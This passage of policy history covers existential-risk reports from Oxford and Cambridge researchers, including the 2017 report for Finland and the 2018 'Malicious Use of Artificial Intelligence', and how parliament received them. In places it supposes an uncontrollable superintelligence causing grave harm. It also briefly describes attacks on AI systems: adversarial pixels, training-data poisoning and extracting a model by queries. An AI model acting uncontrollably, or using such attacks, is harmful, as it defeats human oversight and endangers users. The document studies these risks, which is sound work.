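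The calculation is sound, but the number that goes into it is not an estimate of anything. Stern's economists needed to decide how much weight to give people in the distant future. They thought it unfair to count someone's welfare for less merely because that person will live later. But if every future year counts equally, a benefit that continues for ever adds up to infinity, and so does every other permanent benefit, which makes comparison impossible. The economists avoided this by assuming a small, constant chance that humanity will no longer exist to enjoy the benefit. With a chance of 0.1 per cent a year, a benefit of one unit a year for ever is worth:

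1 + 0.999 + 0.999² + … = 1 ÷ 0.001 = 1,000 units

Any small positive number would have made the sum finite; a chance of 0.01 per cent, for example, would have given 10,000 units. The assumption also makes little sense as a long-term forecast, because it implies that humanity has only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting another 10,000 years, roughly the time since farming began.

Peter Sandman, an American specialist in risk communication, traced the mistake in *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events* (2016). The body of the report used the verb "suggested", which he considered technically accurate but misleading, since Stern had suggested the figure only for use in a model. The full-page version then called it an "estimate", and The Atlantic's writer presented it without conditions. After a critic posted a detailed objection on Tumblr, the Global Priorities Project published a correction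 that accepted the main point and linked to the critic's post. It also persuaded The Atlantic to change its text. The magazine's note about the change contained a new mistake, giving the annual chance as .01 when 0.1 per cent is .001.

FHI's 2014 brief had also used 0.1 per cent a year, but for technological catastrophe, while Stern's figure was for extinction from any cause. The figures match by coincidence, so neither supports the other.

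Sandman thought the correction hardly affected the report's argument, because people take precautions against unlikely car crashes and should do the same for unlikely catastrophes. But the correction did more damage than that. Governments spend money on road safety because they can count the deaths and see whether seat belts reduce them. The comparison with car crashes seemed to show that extinction was a similarly measurable danger. Without Stern's figure, it shows only that an unlikely event can be worth preventing, which few officials would deny.

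His explanation of why people neglect such dangers is more useful. He observed that any driver can list ways to avoid an accident, but proposals for preventing an AI takeover or a nuclear war are much more debatable. Many people believe that nothing would work, or that nothing they did would matter, and telling them again how serious the danger is won't change this. He also thought that people round an extremely small chance down to zero. So a list of things within their power might be more useful to diplomats than a better estimate of the risk.

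### How the Finnish project chose its proposals

The Global Priorities Project's *Existential Risk* (2017) tried to provide such a list. Finland's foreign ministry paid for the project, and the authors also thanked it for advice. The ministry's role makes this the clearest case up to then of a government wanting a report from these researchers.

Work began at a workshop in Oxford on 8 and 9 February 2016. Twenty academics and policymakers from Britain, the United States, Germany, Finland and Sweden proposed goals achievable within five to ten years. FHI and the Global Priorities Project had mostly settled the broader aims beforehand. The participants produced more than 140 ideas, according to FHI, and the groups' lists overlapped so little that there were probably many more to find. In separate sessions, they rated the ideas for impact and for tractability (how easy it would be to make progress).

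The three highest-ranked ideas were side events on existential risk at conferences such as Davos, a $1 million prize for alternative food supplies, and international planning for engineered pandemics. Ideas for building knowledge and awareness generally ranked higher than direct precautions. For example, persuading a large country to store six months' worth of food and fertiliser often received a lower rating. The organisers admitted that this might reflect the participants' expertise. Researchers and policy specialists might favour research and policy events.

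A joint session of FHI and CSER in June 2016 produced more ideas, and the authors added their own. The report's appendix gives a total of 107 proposals, fewer than FHI had reported from the February workshop alone, presumably because someone had merged similar ones. The authors removed duplicates, proposals too vague to imply an action, proposals that only one particular organisation could pursue, and proposals irrelevant to the international community, such as measures mainly for a specific group of researchers. Each author then scored the remaining ideas separately, in random order, for difficulty, value and the resources already going into them.

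The authors kept seventeen ideas, the fifteen with the best total scores and two from categories that would otherwise have disappeared. They investigated them all, developed six further with help from specialists, and ended with three recommendations. This was more systematic than the selection of risks for the 2015 report, and the appendix gives a reason for most of the rejections. But the scores were the authors' own judgements, and averaging several people's judgements does not remove a bias they share.

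FHI describes a full-day workshop in Helsinki with several government agencies, followed by meetings at the Office of the President and with groups working on policy planning and arms control. FHI does not name the officials or record their views, so its account is evidence of access to the top of the Finnish state but not of agreement. It is still better evidence of contact than a speaking engagement, because Finland had chosen to pay for the work under discussion.

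The authors launched the report at the Finnish embassy in London. The University of Oxford's *World leaders warned of existential risks in new report* announced the event, and Phys.org's copy of the announcement gives the date as 3 February 2017. Farquhar told the student newspaper Cherwell that the authors intended to work with the Finnish government and others to carry out the recommendations (*World is facing existential risk, says Oxford University report*, 2017).

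### The case the authors made to diplomats

Much of the paper's argument repeated the one about global public goods in FHI's 2014 brief. The paper gave more attention to the problem across generations, where people alive today gain by doing nothing and later generations suffer the results.

The report used a thought experiment by the Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit to explain why extinction is especially bad. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of humanity, and one that kills everyone. He thought most people see the greatest difference between peace and the first war. But he believed the difference between the two wars was far greater, because survivors of the first could rebuild and have a future of perhaps a billion years, while the second would leave no one to do so. The report noted that survivors might never recover, and it warned against overconfidence in the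 argument, since people can reasonably disagree about ethics.

They made a more practical argument for officials who distrust thought experiments. Governments planning nuclear waste storage already consider periods of thousands of years, and sometimes a million, on the principle that future generations deserve as much protection as the present one. Extinction would leave future generations with nothing, so the same principle should apply to it. A diplomat could accept this without accepting Parfit's valuation of the distant future. However, radioactive waste is certain to exist, and the principle doesn't show how much to spend on a danger that is uncertain.

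The authors also described an experiment in which researchers asked three groups how much they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88, so people barely took the number of birds into account. The authors expected officials to make a similar mistake about risks to billions of people.

They cited the Montreal Protocol as evidence that countries can nevertheless cooperate. This treaty, which restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer, came into force in 1989, only a few years after scientists discovered serious damage. Almost every state has ratified it, although nobody can enforce it centrally and much of the benefit will go to people not yet born. They accepted that other risks might be much harder to address. Governments knew which chemicals to restrict to protect the ozone layer, but there was no equivalent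 list for AI in 2017.

### Three recommendations

The authors wanted governments to develop rules for research on solar radiation management, a form of geoengineering that cools the Earth by reflecting sunlight back into space. The leading method would spray fine particles into the upper atmosphere. It could work quickly and cheaply, so countries suffering from climate change might be tempted to use it. But if a thick layer of particles were offsetting a great deal of warming and the spraying stopped for more than a few months, temperatures would rise very fast. A war or pandemic could stop the spraying, adding rapid warming to the original disaster.

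No treaty dealt specifically with this research. The report cited five existing principles from Oxford researchers, which include publishing results, assessing effects independently and having rules in place before anyone uses the technology. A draft code of conduct was more detailed and included compensation for people harmed. The report took no position on whether governments should already write rules for using the technology as well as for studying it. As with AI, rules written too early may not fit the technology that eventually appears, but if governments wait, somebody may be ready to use it before the rules exist.

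The report's recommendation on pandemics concerned diseases that people had deliberately made more dangerous. Existing plans dealt mainly with natural outbreaks within one country or region, and plans for deliberate attacks tended to assume known diseases such as plague and smallpox. The report proposed international plans for much worse cases, which officials would test in exercises. The simplest kind is a tabletop exercise, in which the people responsible talk through what each would do. The report credited an earlier smallpox exercise with helping to persuade the American government, in 2002, to buy enough vaccine for every citizen.

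They also described an obstacle, which is that a country that plans openly with others may have to reveal what its laboratories and emergency services can do. They suggested starting with countries that already cooperate closely, such as members of the European Union or the Five Eyes intelligence partnership. This would be easier to arrange, but it would exclude many of the countries whose cooperation would be needed in an outbreak.

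Their remaining recommendation was to increase international attention to existential risk and support for reducing it. They offered several ways to do so:

- a resolution of the United Nations General Assembly that would recognise the possibility of human extinction
- further reports by governments, universities or UN bodies
- short courses for diplomats and security officials, like a session the authors had taught at the Geneva Centre for Security Policy
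- officials or committees to represent future generations, as in Wales and Finland
- a UN office for existential risk, which might begin as a team inside an existing agency

Foreign ministries know how to take these actions, which partly answer Sandman's complaint that people see nothing they can do. But the actions would make people safer only indirectly, and the authors admitted that governments might carry out all of them without any tangible result. A weak commissioner for future generations could do harm if other departments assumed that the subject was no longer their responsibility. The authors also considered recommending that reckless endangerment of humanity be made an international crime. They decided against it because amending the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court would be very difficult and important states had never ratified the treaty.

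They started early because diplomacy is slow. A protocol banning blinding laser weapons was a small change to the law of war. A state first raised the subject in 1986, the protocol came into force in 1998, and by 2016 it had 107 parties. A treaty on a commercially valuable technology would probably take longer. This is some reason to draw attention to the subject early, even when nobody knows what the eventual agreement should contain.

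### Why none of the recommendations was about AI

The report has a short section on AI, but its executive summary does not mention AI by name. The summary lists nuclear war, engineered pandemics and "other catastrophes resulting from emerging technologies". The University of Oxford's announcement presented pandemics, extreme climate change and nuclear war as three of the most pressing risks and left out AI. Halstead also left it out when he told Cherwell which risks the report had surveyed, in a list that went from climate change to asteroids. An official who read only the summary, or heard about the report from the press, would have had little reason to connect it with AI.

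The section reports a survey by Müller and Bostrom in which the median expert gave a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2040, and a 75 per cent chance that superintelligence would follow within 30 years. Multiplying the two gives a 37.5 per cent chance of superintelligence by 2070, though strictly one shouldn't multiply medians from different questions. Beckstead and Ord had given 2050 as the date for a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI, but they used only the answers of the most-cited researchers, while the 2040 date probably covers everyone surveyed. The Global Priorities Project warned that the sample was small and perhaps unrepresentative, and that subjective opinions are unreliable. It concluded only that superintelligence was possible enough to take seriously.

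They wrote that superintelligence might upset the political balance between states or help people create other dangerous technologies. It might also cause grave harm through unintended consequences, because it would be hard to keep a very powerful and opaque system acting for human good. Researchers had only recently recognised several of the technical problems in preventing such accidents, they wrote, and a superintelligence built before anyone solved them could itself be an existential risk. They did not invoke an intelligence explosion or claim that designers must specify human values exhaustively, so their argument depends on fewer disputed assumptions than Armstrong's chapter did and is easier for a diplomat to accept.

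The report does not explain why it makes no recommendation on AI. None of the shortlisted proposals in the appendix is specifically about AI, so no AI-specific proposal was rejected in the later rounds. The appendix does not list all 107 original ideas, so it is unclear whether any of them was about AI. A lack of expertise is an unlikely explanation, because the report thanks Armstrong, Shulman and several other people who worked on AI, and Snyder-Beattie was at FHI.

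The selection rules are a more likely reason. The authors removed proposals that mainly concerned a specific research community, as most practical ideas for making AI safe did in 2017. A panel looking for work suited to diplomats would probably have rejected the safe testing environments proposed in FHI's 2014 brief.

The authors also believed that governments had few tools for dealing with superintelligence and that it was unclear what new ones should look like. For poorly understood risks, they generally preferred measures that would make later action possible, such as research and education. On this view, the recommendation to raise international attention covered AI indirectly. But uncertainty can't fully explain why AI got no more than this, since geoengineering was also undeveloped and the authors still recommended rules for research on it. The difference is that geoengineering had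 a known method, an obvious cross-border harm and draft principles that governments could discuss, while nobody had prepared anything comparable for AI.

A dramatic increase in funding for existential risk research might have helped AI safety more directly. This idea was among the last six, but the authors dropped it after feedback from a workshop and recorded no further reason. The participants may have thought that foreign ministries were the wrong source of research money, or that researchers would look self-interested if they asked for more funding.

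The report's caution may also have been partly tactical. It advised anyone raising the subject to avoid alienating researchers and technology companies, whose help would be essential. It also said that publicity is very hard to take back, as the car-crash comparison had shown. A call for international control of AI in early 2017, without a definite proposal, could have annoyed the people who would have to do the technical work.

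### Evidence to the Commons and the Lords

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee held an inquiry into robotics and AI in 2016. Cotton-Barratt gave it written and oral evidence in April and May, around the time *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016* was published. According to an FHI bulletin, the committee's October report, *Robotics and artificial intelligence*, refers to his oral evidence and cites a written submission. Readers can check this against the report, but the bulletin's broader claim that policymakers had consulted FHI about AI several times is harder to verify.

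The citations don't show that the MPs shared the witness's concerns about superintelligence. The committee concluded that it was too soon for sector-wide regulation. It recommended a standing commission on AI at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science, to examine the technology's social, ethical and legal effects. This resembles Beckstead and Ord's modest advice to study the problem and watch for developments. But many other witnesses could have supported a commission for reasons unrelated to extinction, such as privacy or jobs, so the recommendation is poor evidence of FHI's influence.

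The MPs could not rely on agreement among experts either. In the same year, Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell published "Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence" in MIT Technology Review. The article was a reply to Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher who had argued in the magazine that experts did not see superintelligence as a threat. Dafoe was also working with Katja Grace and John Salvatier on a new survey of AI researchers, but its results came too late for the committee.

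The House of Lords appointed its own select committee on AI in 2017. Before the committee reported in April 2018, researchers from Oxford and Cambridge published a report on how criminals, terrorists and governments could misuse AI, which gave the committee a more immediate subject than superintelligence.

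## February 2018: the report on malicious uses of AI

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) covers how criminals, terrorists and governments might use AI to harm people over the next few years, and how others could prevent it. It was the first full-length report in the series to deal with AI alone. It barely covers the danger that had most worried FHI, a highly capable system that nobody can control.

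### The workshop and the authors

Miles Brundage of FHI and Shahar Avin of CSER chaired a workshop called "Bad Actor Risks in Artificial Intelligence" in Oxford on 19 and 20 February 2017. The 36 participants heard talks on cybersecurity, AI and robotics, then discussed possible attacks and defences in groups. On the second day a smaller group agreed that the field needed a research agenda. They voted on which precautions seemed useful and tractable, much as the Finnish project's participants had done in Oxford a year earlier.

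Brundage and Avin led the drafting and sent the text for review to everyone who had attended the workshop and to some other experts. CSER's website lists the report as a peer-reviewed paper, but the report's appendix mentions no other review. The workshop followed the Chatham House rule, under which people may repeat what they hear but not who said it, so outsiders can't tell who argued for what. No participant listed a government post as their affiliation, whereas Finland's foreign ministry had helped to shape the earlier report for diplomats.

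Cussins (2018), in *How to Prepare for the Malicious Use of AI*, counted 26 authors from 14 institutions. She was writing for the Future of Life Institute, which had paid for part of the work. Eleven of the authors belonged to FHI or CSER, including Farquhar and Belfield, who had co-written the report for Finland. The rest brought experience that the two institutes mostly lacked:

- Jack Clark, Michael Page and Dario Amodei worked at OpenAI, then a non-profit AI laboratory, and could judge what new systems were able to do.
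- Peter Eckersley was chief computer scientist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American group that defends privacy and free expression online.
- Paul Scharre and Gregory Allen came from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank on defence. Scharre specialised in autonomous weapons.
- Hyrum Anderson and Bobby Filar, of the security company Endgame, had run experiments in which AI learned to evade malware detectors.
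- Several academics knew a relevant subject well, such as Rebecca Crootof on the law of autonomous weapons and Thomas Zeitzoff on social media in conflicts.

Some of the interest in these near-term problems came from people thinking about the long term. In May 2016, according to notes published by Open Philanthropy (2016), Eckersley discussed AI and computer security with two of its staff, who were looking for ways to support policy work on long-term AI outcomes. One of them, Helen Toner, later co-wrote the report.

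### Deliberate harm, within five years

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* covers only AI that already existed, at least as a research demonstration, or was "plausible in the next 5 years", that is, by early 2023. Ó hÉigeartaigh gave a longer period in the University of Cambridge's publicity, *Global AI experts sound the alarm*, where he described the report as imagining the next five to ten years.

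*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* was also limited to cases in which a person or organisation sets out to undermine someone else's security, either by using AI or by attacking an AI system. This excluded accidents, and therefore most alignment research, as well as indirect harms such as mass unemployment. It also excluded dangers that arise without malicious intent, such as a conflict that escalates because autonomous weapons react too quickly, or a race in which developers skimp on safety, for which the report cited the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. The report described these dangers as urgent but left them to others.

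*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* includes a paragraph near the beginning on machines that surpass people at everything. It cites Grace's 2017 survey on when such machines might arrive, and puts the consequences outside the report's main scope. The conclusion returns to the subject briefly and describes hypothetical, very capable systems with a "just add your own goals" property, which people could steal or build and then direct at any target. Like the orthogonality thesis, this assumes that an intelligent system could have almost any goal. But in the report's scenario a person has chosen the harmful goal, while in Bostrom's argument the designers may have chosen a harmless one and specified it badly.

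Within these limits, the subject becomes a contest between attackers and defenders, and governments already employ defenders. Police forces investigate fraud, intelligence agencies look for terrorists, and aviation authorities keep drones away from airports. They can all see that criminals will want cheap new tools, whether or not they believe in an intelligence explosion. Governments were also much better equipped to deal with crime than with superintelligence. In the defence press, C4ISRNET's *The terrifying future of malicious artificial intelligence* (2018) linked the report to the previous week's Munich Security Conference, where officials had worried that NATO countries were ill-prepared for AI.

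Because the report covered only malicious uses, an official could finish it believing that AI is dangerous only in the wrong hands. The original worry was about a system that would be dangerous no matter who used it.

The report's definition of malicious use covers any practice intended to compromise the security of "individuals, groups, or a society", so it includes a government's use of AI to suppress dissent. This was also awkward for security ministries, because the officials best placed to act on the report worked for some of the organisations it warned about.

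### How AI changes an attack

The argument starts from six properties of AI:

- **Dual use.** The same technology can serve beneficial and harmful ends. Software that finds flaws in other software helps both the people repairing it and the people attacking it.
- **Efficiency and scale.** An efficient system, once trained, does a task faster or more cheaply than a person. A scalable one can do it many more times if its owner adds computing power or makes copies.
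- **Ability beyond human limits.** AI already played chess and Go better than any person, and the authors saw no reason in principle why human performance should be the ceiling for most other tasks.
- **Distance.** An attacker who uses an autonomous weapon need not be present or look at the victim.
- **Rapid spread.** Researchers often reproduced new algorithms within days or weeks, although computers and robots were harder to obtain.
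- **New kinds of fault.** A few altered pixels can make an AI system misread a stop sign that any person would recognise. Attackers can also corrupt the data from which a system learns, or exploit a badly designed goal.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* predicted three changes based on these properties. The first was that existing threats would expand, because cheaper attacks are available to more people, who can carry them out more often and against more targets. Distance might also make people more willing to attack. The report noted that even drone operators, who watch their targets on a screen, often develop post-traumatic stress, so removing the operator from the scene altogether could increase that willingness considerably.

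*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* also predicted new threats. Some would use AI to do things that people cannot, such as imitating a particular person's voice or steering every drone in a large swarm. Others would exploit faults in the defenders' own AI systems. If one central system controls many robots, a single successful attack could make them all fail at once, whereas a thousand human drivers would be unlikely to fail at the same time.

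Finally, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* predicted that the typical attack would become more effective, more precisely targeted, harder to trace, and more likely to exploit flaws in AI systems. Crude attacks would continue but make up a smaller share of the total.

Email fraud illustrates the argument. In ordinary phishing, a fraudster sends the same message to huge numbers of people and makes money even though almost nobody believes it. In spear phishing, the fraudster studies one person and writes as a friend or colleague would. This works far better but takes skilled labour, so fraudsters have had to choose between reaching many people and convincing a few.

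Suppose, using invented numbers, that a tailored message takes £20 worth of work and deceives one recipient in 100. The fraudster breaks even when:

chance of success × amount stolen = cost of the message

1/100 × £2,000 = £20

If each attempt costs £20 of human labour and one in 100 succeeds, only people with more than £2,000 to lose are worth targeting. If software cuts the cost to 20p, the break-even amount falls to £20, and nearly everyone is worth targeting. Better email filters would help, but perhaps not enough. If they cut the success rate to one in 1,000, the break-even amount would rise to £200, still only a tenth of what it was when people did the work.

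This reasoning assumes that preparing the message takes most of the effort. A fraudster must also collect the money and avoid arrest, and if those tasks are what limit fraud, making messages easier to prepare will increase crime by less than the calculation implies. The authors expected criminals to automate some of the other work too, including payment processing and conversations with ransomware victims.

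*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* cited some evidence that the labour of tailoring fraudulent messages could be automated. In 2016, researchers at ZeroFox, a security company, demonstrated a system that wrote tweets to match each recipient's interests and included a link, which a high proportion of recipients clicked. The link was harmless, so the experiment measured only how readily people click, which is one step in a fraud.

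### Digital, physical and political security

The authors divided the threats into three domains and listed "points of control" for each, meaning places where somebody could intervene.

| Domain | What AI might make easier | Who could intervene |
|---|---|---|
| Digital | Tailored fraud, finding software flaws, evading detection | Email and cloud companies, software makers, security researchers |
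| Physical | Attacks with drones and robots, sabotage of driverless cars | Robot makers and sellers, aviation authorities, agencies that control explosives |
| Political | Surveillance, targeted propaganda, forged video | Social media companies, news organisations, legislators |

In digital security, attackers and defenders both had a reason to automate. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* cited a survey of organisations in eight countries in which 82 per cent of decision-makers reported a shortage of cybersecurity skills. Defenders already used AI to detect spam and malware, and centralisation helped them because a large email company can learn from attacks on all its users. But AI was still weak at carrying out attacks. In a 2016 contest run by DARPA, programs attacked one another while defending themselves, and the winner did poorly when it later faced human experts.

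*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* was more pessimistic about physical attacks. A company can protect millions of inboxes with one filter, but a net or radar protects only the place where it is installed. Airports and military bases can afford these defences, which are generally too expensive for crowded streets. The report therefore expected the gap between attack and defence to grow in the near term. It was more hopeful about controlling the supply of drones and explosives. One company, DJI, held about 70 per cent of the world market for consumer drones, so a rule imposed on a few manufacturers could cover most of them. Governments also had long experience of restricting explosives, which an attacker would need whether or not the drone was autonomous.

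Political security was the broadest domain and the hardest to measure. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* warned that convincing forgeries could weaken video as evidence and make it easier for guilty people to dismiss genuine recordings as fake. It acknowledged that nobody knew how far automated accounts had changed public opinion. In late 2017, while the report was being written, people began to circulate "deepfakes", videos in which software had replaced one person's face with another's, mostly in pornography. Reddit and other sites restricted them, which according to the report had probably slowed their spread at least somewhat. The report offered little that would work in authoritarian states, because most of its countermeasures depend on companies, courts or voters being able to resist the government.

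Four short stories illustrate the domains. In one, criminals use a personalised advertisement to infect the computer of a woman who manages a security robot. In another, ransomware extorts €300 each from tens of millions of people, and the emergency countermeasures break millions more devices. In the third, an assassin sends a cleaning robot into a German ministry to kill the finance minister. In the last, police arrest a man because software connected his angry posts with his purchases for a protest.

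The stories help officials imagine specific remedies. Cussins suggested that the cleaning robot story might lead policymakers to consider a register of robots, because investigators in the story can trace the machine to a shop but not to the buyer. In the story about the arrest, the police officer boasts of 99.9 per cent accuracy, and the report leaves readers to notice the statistical problem. If one person in 100,000 were planning violence, and the system were wrong about one person in 1,000, it would flag about 100 innocent people for each guilty one.

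### Four recommendations and a research agenda

The recommendations respond to a problem the workshop identified. Policymakers without technical knowledge may write bad rules, and researchers may avoid discussing misuse because they fear damage to their field's reputation, a loss of funding or premature regulation. If researchers avoid the discussion, the rules will be worse, which will make researchers even more reluctant to take part.

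The report made four recommendations. Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers on malicious uses, and avoid measures that impede research unless the benefits justify it. AI researchers and engineers should take dual use seriously when choosing what to study, and warn the relevant people when they foresee harmful applications. The AI community as a whole, including its policy specialists, should adopt good practices from fields with more experience of dual-use problems, such as computer security. It should also bring more people into the discussion, from national security experts to civil society and the general public.

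A minister could comply with the first recommendation by holding some meetings. FHI's 2014 brief had been much more specific, but Brundage and colleagues were deliberately vague, because they thought detailed proposals might prove unworkable and preferred to identify subjects for investigation. They chose four:

- **Learning from cybersecurity.** AI developers would make extensive use of red teaming, in which a friendly team attacks a system to find its weaknesses. Developers and security researchers would also work out how to report faults privately, and chip designers might add features that prevent people from copying a trained system.
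- **Openness.** Researchers and laboratories would reconsider how much to publish.
- **A culture of responsibility.** Universities, employers and researchers would look at ethics teaching, professional standards and protection for whistleblowers.
- **Technical and policy solutions.** Engineers would develop better protection for privacy, while legislators and regulators considered matters such as liability and whether hacking laws cover attacks on the data from which an AI system learns.

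An appendix lists further questions on all four subjects, several of which anticipate later policy debates. They include whether governments could monitor computing hardware roughly as inspectors monitor nuclear material, and whether software that talks to people should have to identify itself as software. The report does not answer either question. Outside checks on AI developers, which became a major theme of the next reports, hardly feature.

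Some recommended practices already existed in government. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* noted that the British and Canadian signals intelligence agencies had released free cybersecurity tools, although competition between states usually discourages such sharing.

### How much to publish

AI researchers usually put their papers online immediately, often with the code, so that others can check and extend the work. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* acknowledged these benefits at length, but asked whether researchers should sometimes delay publication or withhold a result, because attackers can download the same code.

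The most useful observation in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* is that openness is a matter of degree. A laboratory can publish a rough description, an outline of the method, the full code, or a trained system with instructions. The less it releases, the more skill and computing power another group needs to reproduce the result. Every restriction therefore hinders honest researchers as well as criminals. The report gives the example of software that imitates a particular person's voice, which a fraudster would find useful but security researchers would also want to examine.

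The report suggested that researchers could assess the risks of a result before publishing it, as some biologists and computer scientists already did. Laboratories could share dangerous results only with organisations that met agreed standards of security and ethics. Under "central access licensing", a company could keep a system on its own computers and let customers use it remotely, which would allow the company to limit how fast anyone used the system and cut off people who broke the rules.

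The report lists weaknesses of central access. An attacker can sometimes reconstruct a system by sending it enough queries. Central access also gives a great deal of power to whoever runs the system, and some people at the workshop considered this concentration of power the greatest threat from AI. The report excluded it because it isn't a direct malicious use. That is a serious gap, because a policy that reduces misuse by outsiders may increase the harm that insiders can do.

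The comparison with computer security is also imperfect. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program tells the company privately and publishes once the company has repaired it. A voice imitation system that works as intended has no flaw to repair, so researchers would have to wait for society to develop a defence, which could take years. The report describes possible institutions that would decide when publication had become safe and protect researchers' credit for the discovery in the meantime. It did not propose creating one. OpenAI would soon have to decide when it was safe to publish its own systems.

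They were equally cautious about state control. Governments had once used export controls to restrict encryption software, which, like AI, runs on ordinary computers and has many legitimate uses. They thought this was probably an example governments should not follow. They also doubted that restricting code would stop a well-funded state, which could use spies to get it, but thought restrictions could hinder less capable attackers.

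### Attack and defence in the longer run

A chapter of strategic analysis covers a time beyond the five-year limit, when both attackers and defenders use AI widely but still need people. The authors did not predict which side would have the advantage. They said confident long-term prediction was impossible and that they still disagreed among themselves about many things.

According to *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, attackers gain if powerful AI tools remain easy to obtain. Defenders also gain from AI's efficiency and scale, provided that their defences are cheap and general. For example, a method that could authenticate any photograph, video or recording would help many more people than separate methods for each.

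The distribution of defences matters as much as their quality. Governments and large companies have the most to lose and can pay for protection, so *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* considered the most destructive attacks, such as those on facilities holding weapons of mass destruction, to be the least likely. Small businesses, poor countries and ordinary people would depend on whatever protection came with the products they used. People harmed by insecure products often can't improve them. If a company loses its customers' data, for example, the customers bear much of the harm, but only the company could have prevented it. This is a conventional argument for regulation, and it gave governments a clearer task than any of the four recommendations did.

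*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* is most optimistic where a solution is visible, needs little coordination and suits the interests of those who must adopt it. It expects protecting people from manipulation to be much harder than protecting computers from intrusion, because a software update can't fix people's weaknesses. Even without a catastrophe, it warns of a steady level of small and medium attacks that would erode trust within and between societies.

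AI could help the police to detect crimes early, perhaps more cheaply than installing physical defences everywhere. But surveillance used to find terrorists can also be used to find dissidents, as in the story of the arrested protester. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* accepted that better policing would not prevent abuses by authoritarian governments. It offered no way to improve policing without risking such abuses, beyond public discussion of which uses are appropriate.

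### Objections

The blog post *What's missing from the Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence report?* (2018) criticized the report for repeatedly calling harms "plausible" without estimating how likely or how damaging they were. Security professionals need both estimates to calculate risks and set priorities. The criticism is fair, because British risk planners could not have used the report to compare the assassin's robot with a flood, or even with the ransomware.

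*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* warned that its scenarios were not definitive forecasts and that some might prove technically impossible within five years. It also argued that disagreement among experts was no reason to delay precautions. That argument justifies doing something, but it doesn't help an official decide what to do first. Still, invented probabilities might have been worse than none, as the 2016 comparison between extinction and car crashes had shown. The report's argument about email fraud doesn't need a probability, because it predicts the direction of change from a fall in costs, and an official can act on that without knowing the exact size of the effect.

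The critic also thought the recommendations favoured the authors, since three of the four would give more priority, and perhaps more money, to research related to AI. The authors didn't ask for money directly in any of the four, but they wrote elsewhere that additional public and private funding would help. Several of their employers could have expected to receive some of it.

In E-Commerce Times' *AI's Malicious Potential Front and Center in New Report*, Daniel Castro, director of the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, objected to the proposals on openness. He said they could slow the development of AI by abandoning a model of innovation that had worked well, and that few people were trying to use AI for harm. The report had presented restrictions only as questions for study, and had warned companies not to use security as an excuse for commercial secrecy. Castro's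 point that few people were trying to do harm is weaker, because the report's central claim is that AI lets each attacker do more, and a few fraudsters who can each write a million convincing letters are a larger problem than many who can each write ten.

Not all the contributors emphasised secrecy. In its own statement, EFF warned that ordinary computers were insecure, and it considered them a poor platform for important AI systems. Eckersley called for large new investments in computer security. These would be worthwhile even if criminals never adopted AI, so the case for them depends less on how far the forecasts can be trusted.

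The most damaging objection to the report was the lack of actual attacks. "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" stated that its authors knew of no publicly documented cyberattack using AI. Its evidence came from experiments by security researchers, including Anderson and Filar, and from the obvious incentives for criminals. It also cited a survey in which 62 per cent of people at a security conference expected attacks using AI within a year. Cylance, which published the survey, sold AI-based security software, so it had an interest in the result.

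Eckersley told E-Commerce Times that with most technologies it is fine to wait until they are in wide use before worrying about misuse, but not when a technology could transform society and the precautions will take many years. The report also said that attacks might already be happening unnoticed, since investigators often can't tell whether a person, a simple script or an AI system wrote a fraudulent message. That explains the lack of documented cases, but it also makes the forecast hard to check, because a rise in fraud could have many other causes.

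## Who read the malicious-use report, and how its forecasts have fared

Politicians in London and Washington were discussing malicious uses of AI within seven months of the report's publication in February 2018. A House of Lords committee learned about AI-written fraud from evidence submitted by FHI and made a specific proposal about research grants. In the United States, the leaders of a House subcommittee quoted the report but proposed nothing specific on the subject. The report's closest link to a practical decision is at OpenAI, where some of its authors worked.

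### The Lords committee and the government's reply

The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence published *AI in the UK* in April 2018, with a section on criminal misuse. The peers described automated spear phishing, which Brundage and colleagues had used as a main example, and credited FHI's written evidence to the inquiry in a footnote. FHI's argument had therefore reached the committee, but the footnote doesn't show that any member had read the malicious-use report.

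FHI was one of several witnesses on the subject, and the committee could probably have written much the same section without its help. NCC Group, a cybersecurity company, told the peers that attackers would inevitably adopt AI once they decided it was "economically rational". Other witnesses explained how altered images can fool an AI system, although the committee noted that most of these tricks failed if someone rotated the image slightly or zoomed in.

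The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence also misreported Cylance's survey. It wrote that 62 per cent of respondents believed hackers were already using machine learning, when they had only expected them to do so within a year. The error made the threat seem better established than it was.

The committee heard a firmer proposal on publishing research than any in the malicious-use report, which had only raised the question of whether researchers should sometimes withhold results. The peers visited the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Cambridge institute where Ó hÉigeartaigh also held a post. Researchers there suggested that about 1 per cent of AI research, on applications with a high risk of misuse, should stay unpublished. Mark Briers of the Alan Turing Institute told the committee that he preferred principles and guidelines to definite rules. He gave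 the example of 3D printing, which can produce both illegal guns and medical advances. Chris Hankin of Imperial College agreed, and pointed to the rewards that software companies pay to people who report security flaws.

The peers did not adopt the 1 per cent proposal. They recommended that universities and research councils require applicants for AI grants to explain how others might misuse their work and how they would prevent it. Brundage and colleagues had made a similar appeal to researchers' sense of responsibility, but the Lords' version would make funding conditional on the explanation. Researchers would also have to consider misuse before deciding whether to publish, while they could still change their plans. However, the requirement would not cover companies that pay for their own research, and applicants would have a reason to understate the danger.

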